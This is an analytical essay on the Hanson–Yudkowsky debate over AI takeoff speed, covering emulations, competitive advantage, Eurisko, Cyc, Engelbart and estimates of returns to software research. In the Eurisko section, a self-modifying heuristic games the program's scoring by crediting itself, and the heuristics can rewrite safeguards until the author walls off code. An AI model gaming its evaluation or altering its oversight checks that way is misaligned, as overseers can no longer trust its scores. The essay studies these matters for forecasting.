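Yudkowsky had objected that Hanson predicted the same growth rate whether the next great invention was a drug or a superintelligence. Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over whatever might come next, and that he did not think every invention would have the same effect. This is a fair defence, but it makes the forecast less useful for AI, because someone who already knows that the next great invention is machine intelligence has a reason to depart from the average.

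### Why emulations would speed up the economy

Hanson looked for an invention that would affect almost everything, since one that improved a single sector could not raise total growth much. He thought even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of the American economy. Wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human workers would matter far more. Hanson thought human brain emulations were the most likely substitute within a century.

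Hanson compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. For centuries the sea had covered one job at a time, and most displaced workers had moved to higher ground, where machines often made their work more valuable. But an emulation can do nearly everything the person it copies can. Once emulations were cheaper than people, the sea would reach a wide plateau and flood a huge number of jobs almost at once.

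Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Firms could copy a trained worker instead of waiting for a child to grow up, which Hanson thought could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computing would improve faster.

Hanson's forecast does not require machines to become more intelligent than people. So even if the world economy began to double every month, that alone would not show that any AI was improving its own mind.

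He also described how the race to build emulations might go. As long as an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, nobody would fund it. Once the cost fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within ten years, and the others would learn from their mistakes. After the first success, investors would invest heavily in rival projects, and Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead". The leader would then have to make its emulations cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. It would probably start selling them early, even at the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be large.

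Carl Shulman doubted that the leader would behave like an ordinary firm. He argued that it could scan a few loyal experts, make millions of copies of them with the same aims, test the copies' loyalty, and regularly restore them from old backups. Such a group would be larger and more united than any cartel in history. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideological movements split, so copies of one person might not stay united. He also expected firms to choose people for their skills rather than their loyalty. Shulman's backups are a good reply to the first point, because copies, unlike twins, can be restored to a state from before they disagreed. Hanson's second point depends on companies rather than governments being in charge.

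A one-year lead is safe only if the takeoff lasts much longer than a year. Hanson recognized this, writing on 30 November that his main difficulty with Yudkowsky's view was the claim that an AI would rise so much faster than rival teams could catch up or react. If Hanson was wrong about the speed, even the small leads he expected could be decisive.

### What lets one competitor pull ahead

Before any takeoff begins, observers can check the factors that Hanson listed as affecting the gap between competitors. The table covers all fifteen. He did not say whether the last two widen or narrow the gap, so their entries are inferences from the rest of his argument.

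| What an observer might see | What it points towards |
|---|---|
| Some competitors have far more resources than others | Local takeoff |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Local takeoff |
| The first to arrive can cheaply seize and defend something valuable | Local takeoff |
| There are many competitors | Mixed: the leader is closer to the runner-up but further above the average |
| Competitors work for a long time, or spend a lot, before anyone compares the results | Local takeoff |
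| Quality depends on a few crucial design choices | Local takeoff |
| Competitors need inputs from one another | Global takeoff |
| Information about methods leaks | Global takeoff |
| Competitors use the same standards and design features | Global takeoff |
| Laws prevent competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Local takeoff |
| Antitrust rules or other social pressures limit how much a few can win | Global takeoff |
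| Firms own large shares in one another or share values | Mixed: they share more information but also mind less if one gets far ahead |
| Each competitor can survive in its own niche | Global takeoff |
| Small differences in quality decide who succeeds | Local takeoff |
| People want to use whatever others use | Local takeoff in market share, though not necessarily in ability |

Hanson thought that the gains from major advances had become more widely shared over history. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of others, and humans got very far ahead of other animals, which could not copy what humans had learned. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads, mainly because their neighbours could learn from them.

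Yudkowsky focused mostly on cumulative advantage and on a factor he added to the list, the speed at which output becomes input. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this factor, and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. The list cannot settle the disagreement because it does not weight the factors. An industry could have leaky information, common standards and dozens of competitors, and one very strong loop of self-improvement might still outweigh them all. The size of the leader's advantage, and whether it grows or shrinks, is therefore better evidence than the number of factors on either side.

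### Sixty doublings

On 10 December Hanson estimated how much growth Yudkowsky's scenario required. He measured an AI's ability by its total capacity to do things, which he compared to economic output. The world has roughly ten billion people, so he reckoned an AI able to take over the world would need about ten billion times one person's capacity, which is ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Since the AI would also start far below human level, he guessed its capacity would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week.

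Hanson called this sixty doublings, though twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66. Sixty doublings in a week means one every 2.8 hours. Over two years, Yudkowsky's upper limit, they would come about every 12 days, which is within the range of doubling times Hanson had forecast for the world economy.

Yudkowsky's correction made the sudden part smaller. He expected two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and nanotechnology, a tenth to three-tenths of Hanson's total of twenty. This is still an enormous jump, but an argument against twenty orders of magnitude in a week does not refute it.

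Hanson's total also depends on adding people's abilities together. In a comment on an earlier post, Yudkowsky had argued that a hundred times as many researchers would achieve much less than the original group working for a hundred times as long. If so, a very fast mind might outpace humanity in research well before it could match all of humanity's output. Hanson himself had asked whether a single measure of "smarts" could describe very different AIs, a doubt that applies equally to his own sixty doublings.

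### Which theories to trust

Much of this disagreement came from the two men's different views of evidence. In "Test Near, Apply Far", posted on 3 December, Hanson argued that theories are far too easy to invent. For example, someone who explains the empty regions of the distant universe with a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. In the same way, people should think about the distant future using ideas that have already worked on familiar problems. Yudkowsky had worked out his ideas for himself, while Hanson took his from the study of economic growth, where he said hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking theories against data.

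Econlib took the preference for observation further than Hanson and dismissed superintelligence itself, arguing that very intelligent people don't seem to make themselves any more intelligent. A reader replied that people can't edit their own source code.

Yudkowsky thought that comparison with past cases was the wrong method for predicting something really new. For example, one can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because one knows what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method works even if nobody has drunk hemlock before. He asked how someone following Hanson's rule, using only ideas tested before humans existed, could have foreseen human intelligence. Hanson admitted that such an observer might well have lacked the evidence to do a decent job. This concession is significant because Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would be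 at least as new as human intelligence had been.

The next day Yudkowsky argued that past data usually fit more than one theory. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. This growth could be explained as progress per year, as progress per hour of human thought, or as the result of ever-larger investments with diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky then asked which well-tested theory Hanson would use if computers had been able to run human-level researchers since 1970. Hanson offered one of his own papers, which used a standard model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky read it and found that it covered cheaper workers but not minds that were faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to an old theory before it no longer counted as tested. Hanson said that standard models combine the number of workers, their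 hours and their speed into one quantity of labour, but he agreed that treating speed differently in research would be reasonable.

Yudkowsky won this exchange, because Hanson had no tested theory of fast researchers either. But Yudkowsky's argument weakens his own case at least as much as Hanson's. If the past fits many theories, it cannot show that Yudkowsky's is right, and he had less outside checking to rely on. The competing accounts of Moore's law make different predictions only once machines do a large share of the research. If research then continues at its old pace, something other than thinking speed was holding it back.

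## The precedents each side cited: Eurisko, self-optimising compilers, Engelbart and Cyc

No machine had ever improved itself to human level, so Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over much weaker attempts at self-improvement: a compiler that optimises its own code, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, Lenat's later project Cyc, and Douglas Engelbart's research team.

### A compiler run on its own code

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. An optimising compiler also looks for instructions that do the same job faster. Since a compiler is a program, its makers can run it on its own source code and get a faster compiler.

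Yudkowsky supposed that an optimising compiler, run on its own source code, might produce a version that was 50% faster, so that an hour's work would take forty minutes. But the new compiler uses the same optimisation methods as the old one. If its makers run it on the same source code again, they get the same compiler twenty minutes sooner. In his reactor analogy, *k* is zero because the first improvement leads to no others.

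A self-optimising compiler gets faster without getting better at finding improvements. Nobody expected otherwise, so the example explains Yudkowsky's idea but is not much evidence for it. Eurisko is a better test, because Lenat designed it to improve the way it looked for improvements.

### How Eurisko changed its own rules

Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, started the project in 1976 because one of his earlier programs, the Automated Mathematician (AM), had stopped producing new ideas. AM made its discoveries by following heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a program towards promising paths. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat called them "compiled hindsight".

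AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson 1984), which is based partly on an interview with Lenat. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme examples, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

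After about 200 discoveries, AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets, and AM was now working with numbers. When he added new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly.

Lenat wanted Eurisko to write new heuristics. *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stores every concept as a "unit", a record with labelled slots. A heuristic is also a unit, and its slots hold the conditions for using it, the actions to take, who or what created it, and a worth score from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics work by examining and changing units, so they can examine and change one another.

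Lenat gives the example of a heuristic called H12, which Eurisko had used many times. A second heuristic was to try generalising anything that had often been used successfully, so Eurisko added generalising H12 to its list of tasks.

When Eurisko reached that task, a third heuristic chose the slot containing H12's quick first test of whether H12 might be relevant. The test had several conditions joined by AND. The third heuristic copied H12 and changed AND to OR in the copy, so that meeting any one condition was enough.

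The copy passed its first test much more often than H12, but it was truly relevant no more often and saved no noticeable time. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another banned generalising the first test at all, and another banned changing the main connective in any slot. Because such bans were probably too sweeping, Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first ban and a variant of the second became permanent.

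Eurisko showed recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. It changed a rule, learned from the failure, and made later changes differently, which a compiler run on its own code does not do.

But Eurisko could not usefully rewrite its control procedure, which chose what to work on. Although Lenat had also stored this procedure as units that Eurisko could change, he reports that Eurisko's attempts to change them "always resulted in bugs". So in practice Eurisko had something like the protected level that Yudkowsky saw in evolution and in human brains.

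Eurisko had a little more success with the rest of its code. It was written in the programming language Lisp, which has an equality test called EQUAL and a faster, stricter one called EQ. Eurisko found that the two were related and tried replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Most of these replacements caused errors, but a few were improvements. Those few resemble the compiler's gain, since a faster comparison doesn't help a program find the next change.

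Self-modification also let Eurisko's heuristics exploit its scoring system. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, soon had a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture. He found this very hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

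### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. Each ship has about 50 design features, each with about ten possible values, so there are around 10^50 possible ships, and no computer could try every combination.

Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and looked for rules that explained which fleets won. It ran for about 1,300 hours and, according to Johnson, simulated some 10,000 battles.

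Most players in the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated that this kind of fleet was the best possible. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of the enemy's 20, and then destroyed the last one. The fleet also included a tiny ship that no normal weapon could hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had survived round after round. Eurisko won the tournament, though Lenat had never played the game.

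The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been long enough the first year. But some of what Eurisko had learned was general enough to use again, especially a rule that the best choice was usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. It won with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat says the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

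Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko about 40%. Eurisko came up with all the unusual designs and the rules behind them. Lenat checked its work after every twelve hours or so of running, deleted heuristics he thought were bad, and rewarded ones he liked. He believed neither could have won alone.

Eurisko's wins are impressive but easy to overrate as evidence about self-improvement. It mostly found loopholes. In one, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat doubted that much of this would apply to real navies. A less extreme version of the same fleet came second in 1981, so Eurisko may not have been as far ahead of every human player as it seems.

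The second win is more relevant to the 2008 debate than the first, because what Eurisko learned in one year made it quicker the next. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this kind of feedback. But what Eurisko learned carried over only to a new version of the same game, and Lenat gives no figure for the time it saved.

### Why Eurisko stalled

In 1983 Lenat was still optimistic. He described Eurisko's work on three-dimensional computer chips as quite successful, and planned to concentrate on it. The results in mathematics were more disappointing. Eurisko started with about 200 concepts, considered another thousand in 500 hours, and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

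Lenat blamed the earlier failures mainly on how he had stored the heuristics. AM's mathematical concepts were short pieces of Lisp, a language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to one concept often produced another that made sense. The first heuristics he tried to improve in this way had only two main slots, IF and THEN, and some of these held more than a page of code, which a random change usually breaks.

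Over six years, Lenat and his colleagues divided the code among dozens of more specific slots. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to three, and changes began to produce useful heuristics. Lenat concluded that representing knowledge suitably mattered even more than discovering new heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a 1984 paper by Lenat and Brown, also stressed representation and reported that learning new heuristics had been much harder than expected.

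Eurisko did some of this redesign itself, creating about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics. But people made most of the changes that got it working, which suggests that its *k* was well below 1.

Other researchers were not sure that anyone had found the real cause. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and then failed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) wrote that AM had not fulfilled its promise, but he credited Lenat with taking the unusual step of going back to explain its problems. A LessWrong article by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox says Eurisko was also limited because someone had to enter many new concepts and heuristics by hand for every subject.

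For decades nobody could check, because Lenat kept the source code private and later said he had no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes how a programmer found it in November 2023, after Lenat's death, in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. Another programmer, seveno4, published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on modern computers, with instructions for starting it but no results.

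The recovered code confirms that Eurisko existed and could run, which some people had doubted, but it has not yet changed what is known about Eurisko's abilities. Lenat did the Traveller work on Xerox machines, so the recovered files, which came from his Stanford account, may not match the version that won. The most useful experiment would be to run Eurisko for 1,300 hours without anyone deleting its bad heuristics, to test Lenat's claim that the program could not have won alone.

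### Cyc and the quarrel over knowledge

Yudkowsky admired Eurisko and wrote that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He thought it had stalled because its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes. Eurisko made them either blindly or by following simple rules, without the abstract understanding that lets people skip most bad options. He added that Lenat had built it before he started "wasting his life" on Cyc.

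Cyc combines a huge database of common-sense facts, such as that people can't be in two places at once, with software that draws conclusions from them. Lenat began it in 1984 after his experience with Eurisko. According to White_Flame, he originally meant it to supply Eurisko with knowledge. In 2008, Cyc still depended mainly on facts that people had entered by hand.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's remark with a post called "I Heart Cyc", reprinted in their book. He said Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that "architecture is overrated". On this view, AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and people should therefore enter knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. Hanson also liked the idea of researchers building one large shared store of knowledge instead of starting each project from scratch.

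Yudkowsky was appalled, and argued that most of what Cyc contained was not knowledge. He proposed a test: replace every English word in a program with a random string, so that "a dog is an animal" becomes "G17 is a G42", and see what the program can still do. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with a little counting and logic, since only its human readers connected the word "dog" with dogs. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of the moon.

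Hanson answered that conversation is also a kind of action. Someone whose words were all replaced with random strings could no longer talk to anybody, but this would not prove that they had known nothing before. He accepted that conversing is only a limited ability.

Yudkowsky's test exposes a weakness in Cyc, but it is a weaker argument against Hanson's general view. A person whose words were scrambled could still cook dinner or recognise a dog, while Cyc had no such abilities to fall back on. That weakness comes from entering facts as sentences. A system could instead get its knowledge from images, practice or huge amounts of text, so Hanson could still be right that AI systems mostly lack knowledge.

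Lenat's work doesn't clearly support either man. His 1983 explanation was about how a program stores its knowledge, which is closer to architecture than to content, but he bet on content when he started Cyc. He never saw what Eurisko could do with a vast supply of common sense. Hanson and Yudkowsky would have learned more from that experiment than from either project alone.

### Engelbart's team

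Engelbart tried to improve people rather than programs. In a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he proposed using computers to help people think, with his own team among the first users. The team would build better tools, then use them to build still better ones. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the first computer mouse shown in public, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up.

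Hanson thought Engelbart's project was almost a perfect test of UberTool's plan. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century before nearly anyone else, knew in detail what to build with it, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team's tools did not seem to make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because it would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that come from a large community.

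Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a *mouse*?" After reading part of the 1962 paper, he took the comparison more seriously and answered it on 26 November. He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a tool can affect. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the work of writing is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a word processor doesn't change. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20% would be 2%.

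Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky said that even a 50% gain would not be enough, and that what mattered was whether the extra productivity went into tools that raised productivity again.

He supposed that a first productivity gain of 50% leads to a second of 10% and a third of 1%. Together they make the team about 67% more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), which is not enough to overtake a world with a thousand times as many brains. The team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

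In this answer, Yudkowsky accepted much of Hanson's case, agreeing that a small team of people with better tools depends on the rest of the world and can't get far ahead of it. He thought an AI could be different because it might do more and more of the outside world's mental work itself. He wrote that to produce a foom, a project has to bring inside itself as much as possible of what drives its progress.

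Whether that is possible depends on where those thousands of small insights come from. A fast AI that can work them out by itself no longer needs Hanson's large community, but if they come mainly from many users trying tools on different jobs, the AI still has to wait for the users. Engelbart's history can't settle this, since nobody on his team could think faster or be copied.

Engelbart's case is also a messy test of his team's methods. He might have gone further if his funding had continued, although a team whose tools made it dramatically more productive should have found it easier to attract money. Yudkowsky pointed out that Engelbart's ideas eventually spread very widely: "computer mice *did* take over the world." They spread over decades and through other people's companies, which is how Hanson expected improvements in AI to spread.

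### What four failures can prove

Both men thought that most self-improvement stalls, so neither expected any of these projects to take off. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a project like these has a 99% chance of stalling if Hanson is right and a 95% chance if Yudkowsky is. One stall then favours Hanson's view by only about 1.04 to one. Four favour it by about 1.18 to one, which would lower someone's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 10% to 8.6%. Even this overstates the evidence, because the four cases aren't independent (Lenat ran two of them) and the compiler was never a serious attempt.

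The precedents also have a selection problem. If an earlier project had set off a foom, the two men would not have been debating in 2008 whether one could happen. Any past attempts they could cite were therefore bound to be failures, whether or not a foom was still to come.

The reasons for the failures could be more informative than the failures themselves, but each man chose the reason that suited his theory. Yudkowsky's explanation that *k* was too low for Eurisko was not a prediction, because he never estimated *k* before knowing how Eurisko had turned out. Hanson's explanation that Eurisko knew too little was not a prediction either. Testing them would mean changing one thing at a time. If Hanson was right, giving a system like Eurisko far more knowledge should make it much better at finding improvements, even with the same basic design. If Yudkowsky was right, extra knowledge should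 help much less than a design that lets the system understand why its own methods work.

A record of how quickly each project found improvements would also help, because a project that eventually stalls can speed up first. The clearest such figures are for AM, whose rate of good ideas fell by more than five-sixths. AM could not change its own heuristics, so this decline may not show that self-improvement has diminishing returns. Eurisko could change its heuristics, but Lenat did not publish the same figures for it.

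## Whether improvement gets harder as it goes on

Lenat's program AM produced fewer and fewer good ideas the longer it ran. Each improvement to a self-improving AI might likewise take more work than the last, but the AI would also be getting better at the work. Its progress would speed up if its ability grew faster than the difficulty, and taper off if it didn't. Most of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over which grows faster.

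Yudkowsky expected an AI's ability to improve itself to grow much faster than the difficulty of further improvement. His main evidence was the evolution of the brain, the only process that had produced human intelligence.

### What evolution found

In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky treats natural selection as a designer of roughly constant strength that has no insight and makes only small changes to existing designs. If better brains quickly became harder to find, each advance should have taken such a designer many times as long as the one before.

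Yudkowsky concluded that evolution had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. It had perhaps even sped up a little, because each new adaptation made others possible. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Homo habilis*. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and about three times what one would expect in a primate with a human's body. Steeply diminishing returns might have required a brain a hundred times as large. A human brain also doesn't seem to need a thousand times as many genes.

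Yudkowsky thought steep diminishing returns often came from a crude method. A commenter, Michael Vassar, had pointed out that people seem to rise through the chess rankings in proportion to the time they spend studying, while a program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing for the same rise. Yudkowsky found this natural, because Deep Blue searched the moves themselves, whereas Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, relied on the regularities behind them. An AI that understood how minds work might have Kasparov's advantage in designing better ones.

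Yudkowsky also noted that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, which he said "lightly suggests" that a few final changes can turn a fairly good mind into a vastly more powerful one. But he acknowledged that the two lines separated long enough ago for many adaptations to build up, so the gap in mental power could be the sum of all of them.

Hanson replied that a factor of four is weak evidence. Four is only two doublings, while Yudkowsky expected his AI to go through seven to twenty. Brain size and an AI's ability are different quantities, but for either one, returns that hold up for two doublings may not hold up for the next five. Hanson also expected designers to take the easiest gains first, as they do in other fields. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, the easy gains should run out at or below human level instead of far above it. That is a good question, but a takeoff can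 be gradual wherever the easy gains run out, as long as each improvement takes somewhat more work than the added ability can supply.

The assumption that selection pressure stayed constant is also doubtful. Yudkowsky himself allowed that selection for better brains may have intensified over the last few million years, perhaps through the choice of mates. If so, selection grew stronger just when brains were improving fastest, and progress could have stayed steady even as further improvement got harder. There is also a selection bias, as with the stalled projects, because only a species whose brains did not stall can ask how hard they were to evolve.

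The history of brains is good evidence against the view that every further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort, but much weaker evidence against the milder slowdown Hanson had in mind.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about investment. A mind can work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it think more or better, and it can use that extra thought to make further improvements of the same kinds. Yudkowsky called the yield of this process "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He quoted a similar question from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked whether a given increase in a system's intelligence lets it design systems that are more intelligent by the same amount.

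One of Yudkowsky's three cases is an "intelligence fizzle", in which *k* is below 1 and results grow only as the logarithm of the work. If an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself, it gains 6.908 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000). If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Then a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy, and building them would not be worth the money.

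In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AIs take over a growing share of mental work, and growth gradually speeds up until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

Yudkowsky borrowed another term from nuclear physics for his own view, the "intelligence explosion". About 0.6% of the neutrons from splitting uranium emerge late, when the fragments break down further. Fermi's reactor reached its *k* of 1.0006 only with these delayed neutrons. With just the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, *k* would have been 0.9946. This is why the reactor's output rose so slowly.

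A "prompt critical" AI, in Yudkowsky's sense, can keep improving through quick changes, such as rewriting its software or renting more computers. If an AI can keep improving only by waiting for new chip factories, *k* may still be above 1, but people will have years to react. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on whether feedback can sustain itself at all and whether it can do so through software alone.

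The paper weighs several kinds of evidence, including chip progress and the improvement of chess programs. Much of the evidence concerns brain size, thinking speed, population and the selection pressure behind each gain in intelligence. These factors need separate treatment because an AI could make a mind larger or faster, while humanity has only been able to add more minds. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that more minds are a poor substitute for better ones. In his view, four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and a thousand scientists who talk to each other do not equal one who has read and can connect everything they know. If he was right, the record of human research understates what an AI could gain from improving a single mind.

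Yudkowsky did not think these arguments settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down its curve for how much improvement a given investment produces, then work out what that curve implies about the past. For example, if a curve implied that human brains should have taken a billion years longer to evolve, its supporters would have to give it up.

Yudkowsky expected only rough answers from this. Fermi knew that his reactor would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium because he understood uranium, and nobody understood minds nearly as well. Yudkowsky thought that probably nobody could predict the date of an intelligence explosion.

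In 2008, Yudkowsky offered growth equations as illustrations, and Hanson complained that anyone can find a model that predicts explosive growth. Requiring a curve to fit the past was a real advance because it meant the curve could turn out to be wrong. But the fossil record is so coarse that many different curves would fit it, and evidence from AI research has since become more useful.

### How much research a doubling takes

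Economists already had a curve of the kind Yudkowsky wanted. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *θ* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, the useful work a program gets from a given amount of computing. The left side is its growth rate, *E* is the research effort at the time, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

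The ratio *λ*/*β* is the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling their efficiency then also doubles the research staff, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). As efficiency rises, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

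For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and there is no penalty for parallel work. At *r* = 1.2, the second doubling takes about 1.78 times as much research (2^(1/1.2)), but the AIs now do research twice as fast, so it takes 0.89 times as long, or 10.7 months, and the third takes 9.5 months. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the one before, so the second and third take 14.3 and 17 months.

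| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 6 times |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17 months | 14 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | about 113 times |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | infinite after 41 months |

In this equation, as in Ord's growth equation, the gap between a flatline and a foom is not "extremely narrow". Over the first five years, every value of *r* from 0.5 to 1.2 gives progress that people could follow. At *r* = 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite, but only after nine years.

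But the starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling took a day instead of a year, efficiency at *r* = 1.2 would become infinite in just over nine days. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last, but efficiency would still grow about 24-million-fold within a year, which would look like a foom to people watching. Yudkowsky's prediction could therefore still be right with *r* somewhat below 1, if AI research starts fast enough once machines take it over. An *r* somewhat above 1 does not guarantee a foom within weeks.

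*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a modern counterpart of Yudkowsky's *k* as the strength of the feedback from better AI to further research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows with each generation of AI. Spending more money or hiring more people can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so progress can be very fast while the ratio is below 1. The ratio can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the extra growth looks like ordinary acceleration at first.

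In Burtsev's model, the time needed to build each new generation also limits the speed of improvement. If the ratio is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, its effect takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however much research is done. For the effect to double every week, a new generation would have to appear about every two days. An AI that edits its own running code might manage that, as Yudkowsky imagined, but it would be much harder for one that has to train a large successor from scratch.

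The ratio can also fall again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a burst of progress could run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that use. And if two processes each account for half of a system's computation, eliminating one only halves the total. Further progress then depends on the other process, which AI may be bad at improving. This is a more exact version of Hanson's objection about the easiest gains. An explosion could still happen, but this is a reason to expect some explosions to stop early.

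### Estimates of the return

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Jones. Epoch AI reports that they found an *r* of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and got 0.25 when it tried to reproduce the result. At these values, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by only 19% to 25%, and steady growth has needed more and more researchers.

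This fits Hanson's view well, though many activities in an economy are unlike writing software. A farmer has to wait a season to test a new crop, while a programmer can often test a change the same day. Estimates for software are much higher.

The best software data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers measure how much each change raises its playing strength. In a 2024 paper, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 remains possible.

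They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, and all four median estimates were above 1. But for these four they had only an average rate of progress over several years, so they trusted the chess figure more. The measures of efficiency also varied. For computer vision, the measure was the computing needed to train a system, which may not fall as fast as the computing needed to run one.

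The next year Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, added an estimate for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central figure was 1.89, and their whole range was above 1. They had little confidence in the estimate because language models also use ideas from other fields, which a count of papers on language leaves out. For example, residual connections, a design feature of these models, owed a great deal to computer vision.

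Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at a single company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew roughly 2.3-fold a year (a continuous rate of about 0.85) and its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year (a rate of about 1.3). If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, total research effort grew at a rate of about 1.15. The efficiency of training language models grew at about 1.1, so *r* is about 0.96. Counting research effort this way roughly halved the estimate for the same technology.

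Two 2025 reports from the research organisation Forethought also put *r* in this region. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 from computer vision data.

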